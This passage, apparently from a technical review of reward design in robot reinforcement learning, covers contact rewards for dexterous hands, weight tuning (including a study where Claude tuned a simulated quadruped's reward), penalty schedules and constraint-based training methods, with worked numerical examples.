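| Shadow, motion capture, locked wrist | 26.4 | 28.5 | 50 (limit) |
| Shadow, cameras | 15.2 | 11.5 | 46 |
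| Allegro, cameras, first set | 27.8 | 14 | 112 |
| Allegro, cameras, second set | 26.6 | 20.5 | 77 |
| Allegro, cameras, third set | 20.8 | 12 | 51 |

A few long runs raise the Allegro averages. The mean over all 30 trials is 25.1, and it falls to 21.4 if every run stops at 50, as OpenAI's did. That is still above the Shadow Hand's 15.2 with cameras, but the two projects differ in the hand, simulator and range of targets as well as the reward. Within DeXtreme, the randomisation method made a large difference. Policies trained with hand-set ranges averaged 10.0 to 14.8, while those in the table used ranges that widened automatically as performance improved.

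Neither reward requires the block to stop at the target, so the block can rotate past it. When Handa and colleagues counted a target only after the cube had stayed within 0.4 radians of it for ten steps (a third of a second), the averages were 16.6 to 21.0 targets. They note that a policy that holds the cube still would need a different reward.

### Rewarding contact

A drop penalty applies only after the grip has failed. *Stable In-hand Manipulation with Finger Specific Multi-agent Shadow Reward* (2023) notes that researchers have rarely studied dense rewards that directly constrain how the hand manipulates an object, because such rewards are hard to define and learn. Rewards for tasks that begin with an empty hand more often include contact terms. The table lists the main kinds of contact term and how a policy can score well on each without securing the object.

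| Term | What it measures | How a hand can score without a secure grip |
|---|---|---|
| Fingertip distance | distance from each fingertip to the surface or to chosen points | all fingertips gather on one side |
| Contact count | number of fingers or links that touch | the hand lies flat on top |
| Opposition | whether the object is between the thumb and a finger | the fingers surround the object loosely |
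| Force coverage | share of pushes and twists that the contacts can resist | one direction stays unresisted |

Lin, Sachdev and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids*, use fingertip distance. They trained a humanoid with two multi-fingered hands for three tasks and transferred the policies to the real robot. Their rewards divide each task into contact goals, which bring the fingers to the object, and object goals, which bring the object to a position. A handover from one hand to the other has four steps:

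1. One hand touches the object.
2. The object rises to a position near the other hand.
3. The other hand touches it.
4. The object reaches its final position.

For the contact goals, the software places "contact stickers" on the simulated object's surface to mark useful places to touch. If xᵢ is the distance from fingertip i to its nearest sticker, one hand's contact reward is

Σ 1/(1 + αxᵢ)

summed over four fingertips, where α sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. With an illustrative α of 50 per metre, a fingertip 2 centimetres away earns 0.5, and one on a sticker earns 1.

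All four fingertips can earn the full reward near a single sticker, because the formula doesn't require them to spread out. The object goals have to correct this, since a hand with all its fingertips on one side can push an object but can't easily lift it. The first hand also loses contact reward when it lets go, just as the stacking arm loses its grasping reward when it releases the brick.

Lin and colleagues also made good contacts easier to find by starting training episodes from recorded poses. To record them, a person moved the simulated hands around near the objects for less than 30 seconds per task, without having to complete the task. Good results on the handover therefore depend on these starting poses as well as the reward.

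*DexArt* (Bao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is a simulated benchmark in which an arm with an Allegro Hand turns taps, lifts buckets and opens laptops and toilet lids. Its reward has three stages. The first increases as the palm approaches the part to be moved, the second is based on contact counts, and the third rewards progress, such as the change in a tap handle's angle.

Bao and colleagues warn that with a distance term alone, the robot may open a laptop with a clenched hand instead of pushing the side of the lid. This could damage both the laptop and the hand on a real robot. Their contact reward applies only when the palm and at least two fingers touch the object. A clenched hand will usually fail this test because its folded fingers cover the palm. They present the clenched hand as a possible outcome and don't say how often it occurred. Their experiments vary the vision network, the training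 objects and the camera position, but not the contact term, so its effect is unknown.

*Dexterous Pre-grasp Manipulation for Human-like Functional Categorical Grasping* (Pavlichenko and Behnke, 2023) rewards a hand for having its thumb and middle finger on opposite sides of an object. Contact alone doesn't ensure this, because the palm and two fingers can all press on the same side. The reward depends on how deep each of six imaginary points between the thumb and middle finger lies inside the object. Closing the hand draws the points together and often pushes them into the object, so the reward encourages a grip without detecting contacts.

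In one simulated task, a hand has to pick up drills, spray bottles and mugs in a way that lets it use them. In one version, the target specifies only the hand's orientation and the position of the index fingertip, such as on a drill's trigger. The hand could meet that target with its other fingers wide open, so a grasp counts as successful only if the object is also 15 centimetres above the table.

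### Force closure

A grip has force closure if its contacts can resist a push or twist in any direction. To test this, software computes the forces each contact can apply without slipping, given the friction. It then checks whether the contacts together can resist forces and torques in many directions of a six-dimensional space, with three dimensions for force and three for torque.

In *Dex-One2Many* (October 2026), Lee and colleagues start from an existing reward of this kind, which equals the share of sampled directions that the contacts can resist by more than a threshold. They found that this share can rise without a stable grasp. For example, when the robot should pick up a brush and sweep a toy cat into a dustpan, the policy may press the brush against the cat without first grasping the brush.

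The problem is that the share is a kind of average. Suppose the software samples 100 directions and the contacts resist 60 of them. Leaning the brush against something might raise this to 80 and increase the reward by 0.2, but the brush can still slip out of the hand in any one of the other 20 directions.

They therefore add the support in the weakest direction, a standard measure called Ferrari–Canny grasp quality:

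grasp reward = share of directions resisted + max(Q, 0)

Here Q is the smallest support in any sampled direction, and the second part counts only when at least two different fingers touch the object. In the example, Q stays at or below the threshold no matter how many other directions improve. The share still earns reward, which gives the policy some guidance before it has a complete grip. Their rule that withholds the later rewards until the hand has lifted the object also uses a positive Q as its test for a stable grip.

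The reasoning is sound, but their experiments don't isolate the new term. When they removed all the dense task rewards together, the simulated robot never learned to sweep. They didn't test whether the original share would have been enough with the two-finger rule and the lifting condition.

### Shaking, squeezing and odd postures

Rewards for hands use the same smoothness penalties as rewards for legs. In DeXtreme, the action-rate and joint-speed penalties discourage shaking, and both are small compared with the bonus for reaching a target. In the example above, the speed penalty subtracts about 12 over two seconds of finger motion, while the bonus adds 250. If the penalty's weight were twenty times larger, it would subtract about 230, and a hand that barely moved would receive nearly as much reward as one that finished the turn.

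Handa and colleagues also filter the joint targets, and they used a stronger filter on the real hand than in training. If the filter's setting is the weight of each new target, the stronger filter increases the delay for slow movements from about 0.19 to 0.3 seconds. They chose it to balance agility and stability, and to keep the hand from breaking and its motor cables from burning, though some cables still burned.

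Penalties on motion don't prevent squeezing. A finger pressing hard against a rigid object isn't moving, and if its target stays constant, the speed and action-rate penalties are both zero. A torque penalty would discourage the squeeze but would also loosen a necessary grip. To hold a 300-gram object between two fingers, each finger has to press with about 3 newtons if the friction coefficient is 0.5, and about 6 newtons if it is 0.25. A torque penalty that favours the 3-newton grip makes the hand drop the more slippery object.

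Too little force also causes failures. When Lee and colleagues start an episode with the object already in the hand, they restore the command that keeps the fingers pressing on it. Without that command, the simulated sweeping success rate fell from over 90 per cent to about 48 per cent, and the brush often slipped or fell.

Varying the simulator's settings may also encourage cautious grips. The DeXtreme policies trained with the widest variation tended to cage the cube with the fingers, which hid its markings from the cameras. The best policy trained with hand-set ranges moved slightly more smoothly and naturally, but it reached fewer targets. Handa and colleagues describe these differences as observations, not the results of controlled tests.

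An unusual posture can suit a robot hand. Andrychowicz and colleagues used no posture term, and their hand still learned many grasps that people use. For precise grips, it tended to use the little finger where a person would use the index or middle finger. The team attributes this to an extra joint in the Shadow Hand's little finger, which makes it more dexterous than the neighbouring fingers. A penalty for differing from a human grasp would have discouraged the hand from using its little finger this way.

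Pavlichenko and Behnke's other version does prescribe a posture, by rewarding movement of the finger joints towards a given grasp. This reward applies only when the hand is within about a hand's length and 1 radian of the target pose. Outside that range, the fingers can push and turn the object first, which is often necessary when a drill is lying on its side.

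## Choosing and adjusting the weights

Designers usually find reward weights by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight teams that described how they designed rewards for self-driving cars. All eight adjusted weights or terms by hand until the algorithm learned to drive acceptably. Locomotion researchers often work the same way. Hwangbo and colleagues spent about two days on the weights for walking and a week on those for getting up.

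### The hand-tuning loop

One round of hand tuning looks like this:

1. Train a policy with the current weights.
2. Watch a video of the simulated robot and check the logged size of each term.
3. Name the fault, such as a dragged hind leg.
4. Change a weight, or add a term that penalises the fault.
5. Train again, and check that the fault has gone and that no new one has replaced it.

Suppose a quadruped stamps its feet. The designer penalises each foot's vertical speed at landing, and the robot starts to shuffle, because a foot that barely leaves the ground lands softly. Adding a reward for lifting the feet stops the shuffle, but lifting them takes more torque, so the designer may then have to lower the weight on the torque penalty.

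The right value for one weight depends on the others. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) records more than 70 training runs for a simulated quadruped. In an early run, weights of 10 on body height and tilt, together with a strong penalty on contact forces, produced a policy that fell in every episode. Several waves of runs later, with the contact penalty a tenth as large and the tracking weights higher, the same weights of 10 improved velocity tracking, though a weight of 12 was again destructive.

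The size of each term also changes as the policy improves. In the first runs of that study, penalties almost cancelled the tracking reward. In the best policy, tracking contributed about 8.7 units, the largest penalty subtracted 0.4, and the height and tilt penalties were close to zero. A designer who looks only at the end of the log may overlook a penalty that nearly kept the robot from learning.

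Random seeds make small changes to reward weights hard to judge. Two runs with identical reward weights start from different random networks and explore different movements, so they can end with different gaits. A designer who trains once per setting may keep a weight because of a lucky seed. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025) note in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* that adjusting a single setting may take four additional training runs.

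Scaling the terms first makes the weights easier to interpret. *SSR* divides each joint's torque by the motor's limit, squares the result and averages it over the joints. This torque term stays between 0 and 1 while the motors are within their limits, so its weight of 0.6 is the most that torque can subtract from the reward in one step. A weight of 0.00001 on raw squared torque doesn't show how large the penalty can get.

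### What goes wrong in trial and error

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this practice through computational experiments, then through a controlled study in which they observed experts designing rewards.

There is evidence that designers can overfit a reward to the learning algorithm and settings they use, so that it works less well with others. A published weight may therefore reflect the algorithm as much as the robot, and a team that copies it with a different discount factor or training method may have to tune it again. Papers don't always describe their setup in enough detail for a team to check for differences. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined ten driving papers and found that only one fully described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step.

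Booth and colleagues also found that experts tend to judge how good each state and action is relative to the others. The algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over an episode, so scores that look sensible individually can favour the wrong behaviour when added together. The distance reward that keeps an arm hovering beside a block has this problem.

Comparing whole episodes avoids this. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how well a reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's. The score can mislead if people's stated preferences differ from their actual ones.

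### Raising penalties during training

Full-strength penalties at the start of training can teach a robot to do nothing, because early attempts at walking are rough and barely move it forward. The table illustrates this, with the last two columns giving the total reward per step with penalties at full strength and at 30 per cent.

| Behaviour | Tracking reward | Full penalty | Total, full penalties | Total, 30% penalties |
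|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Clumsy first steps | 0.15 | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.03 |
| Good walk | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Walking well earns the highest reward whether the penalties are weak or at full strength. But at full strength, the clumsy attempts that come before good walking score worse than standing still, so PPO makes them less likely. With weak penalties, each stage from standing to walking well scores better than the one before, and the designer can raise the penalties once the robot walks.

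In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues gradually increased the penalties during training by multiplying them, but not the task terms, by a single factor. After each iteration, they raised the factor to a power slightly below 1, which moves it towards 1. For example, if the factor starts at 0.3 and the power is 0.997, the factor is 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000.

A simpler option is to increase the weights linearly. In *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a quadruped with an arm to walk on three legs while using the fourth as a hand. The weights on their regularisation penalties start at zero, rise linearly over the first 10,000 training steps and then stay constant. The action-rate weight, for example, is 0.05 after 5,000 steps and 0.1 after 10,000.

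Both schedules run on a timer, so the penalties rise even if the robot hasn't learned to walk. In *Hold My Beer*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tie the factor to progress instead. Their method, SoFTA, trains a humanoid to walk while it holds a drink steady. The factor on every negative term starts at 0.5. SoFTA multiplies it by 0.9999 when episodes last less than 0.4 seconds and by 1.0001 when they last more than 2.1 seconds, and caps it at 1. Getting from 0.5 to 1 takes about 6,900 consecutive increases, so the reward changes slowly enough for the critic to adapt.

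Episode length is an imperfect sign of progress, however, because a robot that stands still also survives for more than 2.1 seconds, so the penalties would rise before it had taken a step. The rule therefore needs task terms strong enough to get the robot moving. Neither team's ablations compare its schedule with constant penalties, so the evidence for these schedules is mostly the argument above and the fact that the robots walked.

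### Separate critics for groups of terms

The critic normally predicts one number, the return from the summed reward, and errors in that prediction can hide small terms. Suppose velocity tracking contributes 100 to the return and keeping the feet away from edges contributes 1. A 2 per cent prediction error is then about twice the whole edge term, so learning to predict that term improves the critic's accuracy only a little.

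Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Humanoid Whole-Body Locomotion on Narrow Terrain via Dynamic Balance and Reinforcement Learning*, give the critic a separate output for each of about twenty reward terms. Each output learns to predict the return from its own term, and the software adds the predictions together to compute the advantage:

V = V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ

In simulation, the humanoid progressed to harder terrain sooner with separate outputs than with one. The comparison covers three seeds and shows training curves, so it is better evidence of faster learning than of a better final policy.

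Separate outputs help by improving the predictions. They don't change which behaviour is best. If every prediction were perfect, the sum of the separate advantages would equal the advantage of the summed reward, and PPO would make the same update.

*SSR* uses three critics, for locomotion, footholds and style, and weights their advantages by 1.0, 0.25 and 0.2. Adding the weighted advantages directly is equivalent to multiplying each group's rewards by those numbers. Some implementations first scale each group's advantages to the same spread, which changes the balance between groups. Suppose locomotion advantages typically vary by 2 and foothold advantages by 0.1. With weights of 1 and 0.25, the direct sum gives locomotion 80 times the influence of footholds. After scaling, the ratio is 4 to 1, matching the weights, and it stays there even if the designer doubles the weight of every reward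 term in the locomotion group.

Scaling can amplify noise once almost every step has a safe foothold, because the remaining differences may be mostly noise. Separate critics still leave the weights within each group to be tuned. The locomotion group in *SSR* has twenty terms, each with its own weight. None of the paper's ablations compares three critics with one.

SoFTA also splits the policy into two networks, one for the legs and waist and one for the arms, each with its own rewards and critic. When Li and colleagues trained a single network on the full reward, a large penalty for an unsteady hand made the robot stop balancing. With two networks, leg control kept improving despite that penalty. The arms also ran at twice the control rate of the legs, so the separate rewards were only part of the difference between the two setups.

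### Automated search

An automated search for weights adds a second loop around training. The inner loop trains a policy with one set of weights, then the outer loop scores that policy and chooses the next set. The score, called the outer objective, must not depend on the weights being searched. It could be the share of obstacle courses completed or the velocity error in a fixed test.

A person still has to choose the outer objective, and the search will exploit anything that objective leaves out. When Kazemipour and colleagues searched for the weights that made their walking hand fastest, the winning policies planted more fingers on their nails. Khandelwal and Gupta found that one type of policy survived most episodes by standing still, so a search that scored only survival would have rated it highly.

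AutoRL, which Chiang, Faust and colleagues applied to robot navigation in 2019, trains a population of policies with different reward weights. It scores each policy on the navigation task itself and uses the results to choose the next weights. It then keeps the best reward and searches for a network architecture in a similar way.

Other searches differ mainly in how they choose the next weights. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and picks the most promising set to try next, which can save many runs when there are only a few weights. Population-based training runs many policies in parallel and replaces the worst with copies of the best that have altered reward weights. Because the weights can change during training, the search can find a schedule as well as a fixed set.

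Designers often search only a few weights and set the rest by hand because the number of training runs grows quickly with the number of weights. Suppose a reward has fourteen weights and each run takes twenty minutes on one GPU. Trying every combination of three values per weight would take 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million, runs. A search with ten batches of 100 policies would need only 1,000 runs, but these would still take two weeks, or six weeks with three seeds per setting.

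Language models can also write the reward. Khandelwal and Gupta report that the reward code generated by Eureka matched or exceeded human-designed rewards on manipulation and locomotion tasks.

### Changing weights as the robot tilts

ROGER, the method of Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, sets the weights during training instead of searching for them over many runs. The designer gives each penalty a threshold, such as the largest acceptable body tilt. If Rᵢ is the estimated size of penalty i and τᵢ is its threshold, the method computes

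Δ = Σ (Rᵢ/τᵢ)², capped at 1

The task reward gets a weight of 1 − Δ, and the penalties share the remaining Δ in proportion to (Rᵢ/τᵢ)². The estimate Rᵢ includes a margin of three standard deviations to allow for random exploratory movements.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2 radians for both roll and pitch, and the robot's estimated roll is 0.1 and its estimated pitch is 0.05. Then Δ is 0.31, and the weights are 0.69 for speed, 0.25 for roll and 0.06 for pitch. If the estimated roll reaches 0.2, the weight on speed falls to 0 and the robot earns reward only by tilting less. The weights can change within a single stride.

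The main test used the Unitree B1, a 60-kilogram quadruped, with the 0.2-radian thresholds. Each simulated run lasted 500 episodes, and each method had more than ten runs.

| Method | Final speed | Behaviour during training |
|---|---|---|
| Speed reward only | 0.6 m/s | tilted more than 30° |
| Fixed penalty | about 0.3 m/s | 3 violations in 25,000 steps |
| CRPO | about 0.3 m/s | 0 violations in 25,000 steps |
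| ROGER | 0.6 m/s | 1 violation in 50,000 steps |

CRPO is an earlier method that trains on the penalties alone after the robot exceeds a limit. The paper describes ROGER's speed as 50 per cent higher than that of CRPO and the fixed penalty, but the reported speeds are 0.6 for ROGER and 0.3 for the other two, which is a 100 per cent increase. The team chose the other methods' settings with a grid search, so they weren't carelessly tuned.

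The real B1 then learned to walk from scratch in five trials of almost an hour each, without falling. It walked at 0.1 metres per second after about ten minutes and 0.3 after forty, and its tilt stayed below 10 degrees. The robot had to drag a 15-kilogram wheeled frame, attached by slack ropes in case it fell. It learned to take short steps with little foot lift, which the team attributes to the need to stay stable while exploring.

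These trials had only two penalties, and the controller was easier to train than the usual neural network. It generated a rhythm, moved eight joints and kept the sideways hip joints fixed. A simulated hopper trained with PPO is closer to common practice. With ROGER it travelled 6.6 metres, 20 per cent further than with the default Gymnasium reward, used 57 per cent less torque and tilted 59 per cent less. However, the default reward has no tilt penalty. When the team removed that penalty from ROGER, the hopper tilted about as much as with the default, so part of the improvement comes from adding a term. The hopper could still fall during training.

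The designer now chooses thresholds instead of weights. A tilt of 10 degrees is easier to reason about than a weight of 0.2, and its meaning doesn't depend on the other terms. But some penalties have no natural threshold. Walking always takes torque, so a torque penalty conflicts with the assumption in ROGER's theory that the best behaviour has no penalty, although ROGER still worked on the hopper.

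### A coding agent does the tuning

Khandelwal and Gupta had an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, do the tuning that a person would otherwise do by hand. Claude worked in a coding environment, and the robot, a twelve-joint quadruped called the DHAV1, was only simulated. A person set broad goals, such as consulting published code for rough-ground settings. Over fourteen waves of runs, Claude edited the reward, started runs on four graphics processors, read the logs, stopped runs that had hung and decided what to try next.

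Some of the agent's most useful work had little to do with weights. Many early runs froze, which it traced to terrain with boxes and stairs. It switched to slopes and random bumps so long runs could finish. It also copied four terms from published code, including a reward for moving diagonal legs together and a penalty on uneven air times. Its first weights for these terms were too strong and produced policies that fell immediately.

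The table shows six later runs. The tracking weights are for linear velocity and turning.

| Change | Tracking weights | Total reward | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate penalties, stronger gait reward | 5 and 2.5 | 116.3 | 0.29 |
| Higher tracking weights, gait weight 1 | 7 and 3.5 | 168.4 | 0.27 |
| Gait weight halved | 7 and 3.5 | 156.3 | 0.271 |
| Height and tilt weights raised to 10 | 7 and 3.5 | 153.0 | 0.266 |
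| Air-time variance weight raised to 6 | 7 and 3.5 | 153.4 | 0.263 |
| Higher tracking weights again | 8 and 4 | 174.1 | 0.282 |

The agent changed a few weights at a time, combined the changes that helped, and stopped when two more rounds of tests brought no improvement. People tune weights the same way, but usually with fewer small tests. The paper doesn't compare the agent with a human tuner, so it is unclear whether the agent was faster or better.

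The last gains are also very small. Khandelwal and Gupta report that the best result recurred five times on different graphics processors. But the repeated run's total and error match the original's to every printed digit, which suggests that both used the same random seed. If so, the match shows that the software is repeatable, but it doesn't show that an error of 0.263 is reliably better than 0.271, because another seed could reverse the order.

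### Why totals under different weights cannot be compared

The last row of the table has the highest total reward but worse tracking than every run except the first. The agent had raised both tracking weights by a seventh. If tracking supplied nearly all of the earlier total of 153.4, the old policy would score about 175 under the new weights. The new policy scored 174.1, so the change of weights alone could explain its higher total. Its velocity error rose by 7 per cent.

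A total can rise because the robot behaves differently or because the designer changed the weights, and the number alone doesn't show which. A change of weights can even reverse the order of two policies. Suppose that policy A tracks better and policy B moves more smoothly:

| Policy | Tracking | Roughness | Total, weights 1 and −1 | Total, weights 5 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 4.20 |
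| B | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 4.15 |

Robot B scores higher under the first set of weights, and robot A scores higher under the second. Both totals are several times larger in the last column, although neither robot has changed.

The same problem affects the study's headline figure. Khandelwal and Gupta describe the rise from early totals of about 7 to 116.3 as a sixteenfold increase. The early and later totals came from different weights, terrain and types of policy, so their ratio is almost useless for judging how much better the robot walked.

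Dividing each logged term by its weight removes part of the problem. When Khandelwal and Gupta did this for tracking, runs with weights of 5 and 7 both scored about 0.88 out of 1. A test in physical units is better still if every policy gets the same commands and terrain, but the figures still need checking. One passage in their paper gives an error of about 0.32 for runs with tracking weights of 7 and 3.5, while the results table lists 0.27. Raising the weights from 5 and 2.5 made tracking worse if the first figure is right, but better if the second is.

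Total reward can also be misleading within a single run if the weights change during training. SoFTA's schedule doubles the penalty factor during training, so the total can fall while the robot's movement improves. ROGER's weights change from one step to the next. To tell whether a policy trained this way is improving, a designer has to score checkpoints from different stages of training with one fixed set of weights, or measure speed, falls and energy directly.

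## Replacing penalties with constraints

A weighted penalty can't keep a motor below 3 newton-metres of torque, because the policy will exceed that limit whenever doing so adds more reward from other terms than the penalty subtracts. A penalty on squared torque also discourages torques of 1 or 2 newton-metres, which don't harm the motor.

A constraint sets a limit in physical units. Since 2023, several groups have trained legged robots with constraints in place of many or all of the penalties.

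### Weights that adjust themselves

Each constraint has a cost, such as the energy used in a step, and a threshold. The constrained problem is

maximise J(π) subject to Jₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every constraint k

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π, Jₖ(π) is the expected total of cost k, and dₖ is its threshold. PPO maximises a single number, so researchers have to convert the problem into one without separate limits.

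The Lagrangian method subtracts each excess from the return, multiplied by a number λₖ called a Lagrange multiplier:

J(π) − Σ λₖ(Jₖ(π) − dₖ)

If the multipliers never changed, this would be an ordinary reward with penalties, and each λₖ would be a weight. But training also adjusts the multipliers:

λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + β(Jₖ(π) − dₖ))

Suppose the limit is 60 joules per episode and the step size β is 0.001. If the robot uses 80 joules, the weight on energy rises by 0.02. If it uses 50, the weight falls by 0.01. The designer chooses the limit, and training finds the weight. (The update printed in Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, has the opposite sign, which would lower the weight when the robot uses too much energy. It is probably a misprint.)

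A barrier method has no multipliers. It maximises

J(π) + Σ log(dₖ − Jₖ(π)) / t

where t sets how sharply the barrier rises near the limit. The slope of the logarithm acts as a penalty weight of 1/(t × margin), where the margin is the distance to the limit. With t = 100, the weight is 0.1 at a margin of 0.1, and 10 at a margin of 0.001. A constraint that the policy satisfies comfortably therefore has almost no effect.

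### Seven robots and one weight to tune

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, used a barrier method to train six quadrupeds and the humanoid Atlas in simulation. The robots weigh between 11 and 135 kilograms. The reward has only three terms, for command tracking, squared torque and smoothness. Eleven constraints cover the rest, and they come in two types:

- A probabilistic constraint limits how often something happens. Its cost is 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the event's frequency. Six constraints of this type cover joint angles, joint speeds, torques, body contacts, body height and tilt, and foot contacts that don't match a gait clock.
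- An average constraint limits the mean of a measured quantity. For example, the feet of the quadrupeds may slide at no more than 0.2 metres per second on average while touching the ground. The other four cover unwanted body motion, foot clearance, maximum foot height and left-right symmetry.

The logarithm exists only while the cost is below the limit, and an untrained policy usually starts above some limits. Kim and colleagues therefore replace each limit at every update with

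max(dₖ, Jₖ(π) + 0.02dₖ)

If the limit on body contact is 2.5 per cent of steps and the robot makes contact in 30 per cent, the temporary limit is 30.05 per cent. The margin is only 0.05 percentage points, so the barrier pushes the policy strongly towards fewer contacts. As the contact rate falls, the temporary limit falls with it until it reaches the real limit.

The team used the same tracking and smoothness weights for all seven robots. They tuned only the torque weight, which ranged from 0.001 for Atlas to 0.03 for the small quadruped Mini-cheetah, before an automatic adjustment for mass. They also changed some limits, requiring a foot clearance of 5 centimetres for the two smallest quadrupeds, 7 for the others and 15 for Atlas, and setting the range of Atlas's hips after watching videos of the robot. Limits on joint speed and torque came directly from each robot's description file.

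The policies also worked on two real quadrupeds, Mini-cheetah and the larger Raibo. In about 25 minutes of outdoor data from Raibo, joint angles, speeds and torques all stayed within their constraints.

To test how well the settings transfer between robots, Kim and colleagues also tuned a conventional reward with twelve terms for Raibo. They then trained ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy and has different legs, with both set-ups, changing only the torque weight to account for its mass. With constraints, ANYmal C tracked commands about as well as Raibo, but with the conventional reward it tracked them poorly and moved its joints far from the normal stance. The penalty for leaving that stance had been large enough on Raibo but was too small on ANYmal C, where the other terms had different sizes.

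This is good evidence that weights can fail to transfer, though it covers only one pair of robots. It doesn't show that constraints improve tracking. On Raibo, the constrained policy had a tracking error of 0.498, against 0.359 for the conventional one. The team attributes the larger error to the quadratic tracking reward. After they switched to an exponential kernel and chose new weights for tracking and torque, the error fell to 0.367. The same weights gave an error of 0.547 on ANYmal C, so tracking did get worse when the robot changed.

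The team also compared how much tuning constraints and penalties needed on a simulated robot that bumped its body, slid its feet and didn't trot. They solved all three problems in three training runs by adding one constraint at a time, while tuning penalties took nine runs. The second count depends on the starting weights. The penalty weight for body contact went from 1 to 10,000 and the one for foot slip from 1 to 1,000, so a better first guess would have saved several runs.

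Foot slip in these runs shows the difference between a penalty and a constraint more clearly. When the team added a reward for trotting, slip rose from 0.09 to 0.12 metres per second. When they added a trotting constraint instead, slip rose from 0.05 to 0.09 but stayed below its limit of 0.1.

### Constraints as terminations

Barrier and Lagrangian methods change the quantity that the optimiser maximises, and usually need a critic for the costs as well. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, avoid both changes. CaT stands for Constraints as Terminations, and it uses violations to reduce the return:

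1. The simulator measures how far the robot exceeds each limit. With a torque limit of 3 newton-metres, a torque of 3.4 is a violation of 0.4.
2. The software divides this by the largest recent violation of the same constraint, averaged over batches of data. If that is 2 newton-metres, the result is 20 per cent.
3. It multiplies the result by the constraint's maximum termination probability. With a maximum of 0.25, this gives 0.05.
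4. It does the same for every constraint and keeps the highest probability, δ.
5. It multiplies the reward at this step and all later rewards by 1 − δ, here 0.95.

The termination affects only the calculation of the return, so the simulated robot keeps moving after a violation and can learn to recover from it. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the return without violations is 100. If a single violation reduces the return to 95, the same violation at every step reduces it to about 16.

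Chane-Sane and colleagues used CaT to train Solo-12, a light quadruped, with more than 60 constraint terms. Knee and body collisions and excessive foot forces are hard constraints, with a maximum termination probability of 1. The others are soft constraints, whose maximum rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the robot can break them while it explores.

The table compares CaT with three alternatives on flat ground in simulation, with results averaged over four seeds. N-P3O is the team's version of an existing method that adds a penalty only while a cost exceeds its limit. ET-MDP, based on work by Sun and colleagues, removes all future reward after any violation.

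| Method | Total reward | Time above torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |
| N-P3O | 593.2 | 8% |
| ET-MDP | 0 | did not learn |
| CaT with hard constraints only | 0 | did not learn |

An untrained robot always violates some constraint, so under ET-MDP δ is 1 at every step, every return is 0, and PPO gets no signal about which actions are better. When all constraints are hard, δ still depends on the size of the violation, but the team found this too strict for the robot to explore. With over 60 terms, an untrained robot is probably close to its largest recent violation of at least one term most of the time, which would keep δ near 1.

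The team reimplemented both competing methods, and their developers might have got better results. The table's version of Sun and colleagues' method omits the learned context variable that the full method uses to deal with the limited range of states that early termination allows. For N-P3O, the team had to turn two foot-timing constraints into rewards because training otherwise struggled to converge.

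Policies trained with CaT then ran on the real Solo-12, with motion capture supplying the terrain map. Each row of the next table covers 160 attempts at stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body.

| Version of CaT | Success | Time above torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking as a reward | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Velocity tracking as a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Style constraints on all terrain | 34.4% | 3.7% |

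In the first two versions, some style constraints, such as keeping the body level, applied only on flat ground. In the last version they applied everywhere, and the robot often failed because it has to tilt its body to climb. A constraint that conflicts with the task can do more damage than a penalty, because the policy can't violate it in exchange for a small loss of reward.

### Why the rewards have to stay positive

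CaT discourages violations only if the robot expects positive rewards. If its expected return is −50, a violation that multiplies it by 0.95 raises it to −47.5, so the policy gains by breaking the limit. Ending the episode by falling also raises the return when each step has a negative reward. Sun and colleagues prove that ending episodes at a violation gives the same best policy as the constrained problem if the termination reward is low enough. One way to ensure this is to add a constant to every other reward.

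Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024) replace penalties with constraints in *SoloParkour*, where they train Solo-12 to climb, leap and crawl using a depth camera. Their reward is the robot's speed in the commanded direction, capped at the commanded speed and negative when the robot moves backwards. They add a survival bonus of 0.5 per step and replace any negative total with 0. A robot that stands still earns 0.5 per step, and one that backs away at 0.3 metres per second earns 0.2.

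The bonus also changes how much a violation reduces the expected return. With an illustrative discount factor of 0.99, a robot that stands still has an expected return of 50, so a δ of 0.05 reduces it by 2.5. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second has an expected return of 150 and loses 7.5. CaT therefore still trades reward against violations, at a rate set by the termination probability and the robot's expected return.

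The real robot climbed a 40-centimetre step, 1.5 times its standing height, in 85 per cent of attempts, crossed a 35-centimetre gap in 70 per cent, and crawled under a 20-centimetre bar every time. In successful simulated runs, the example joints exceeded their torque limit less than 4 per cent of the time on most levels. Without the constraints in the camera-based stage of training, the simulated robot got further but broke the limits much more often, and the team judged those policies unsuitable for the real robot.

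### What the designer still has to choose

Constraints are easier to interpret than weights, but the designer has to think of them. The *SoloParkour* policy respected the motor limits but probably exceeded the battery's current limit, which the team had neither simulated nor constrained. The overload probably damaged the batteries during the experiments.

A limit on an average also permits short violations. Kim and colleagues limit the joint-angle cost to 0.025, and each joint outside its range adds 1/12 to the cost on a twelve-joint robot. One joint could therefore be outside its range 30 per cent of the time without breaking the constraint. Such a limit gives poor protection to a part that breaks at the first overload. They set these limits slightly above zero because a policy whose actions vary randomly can hardly avoid every violation.

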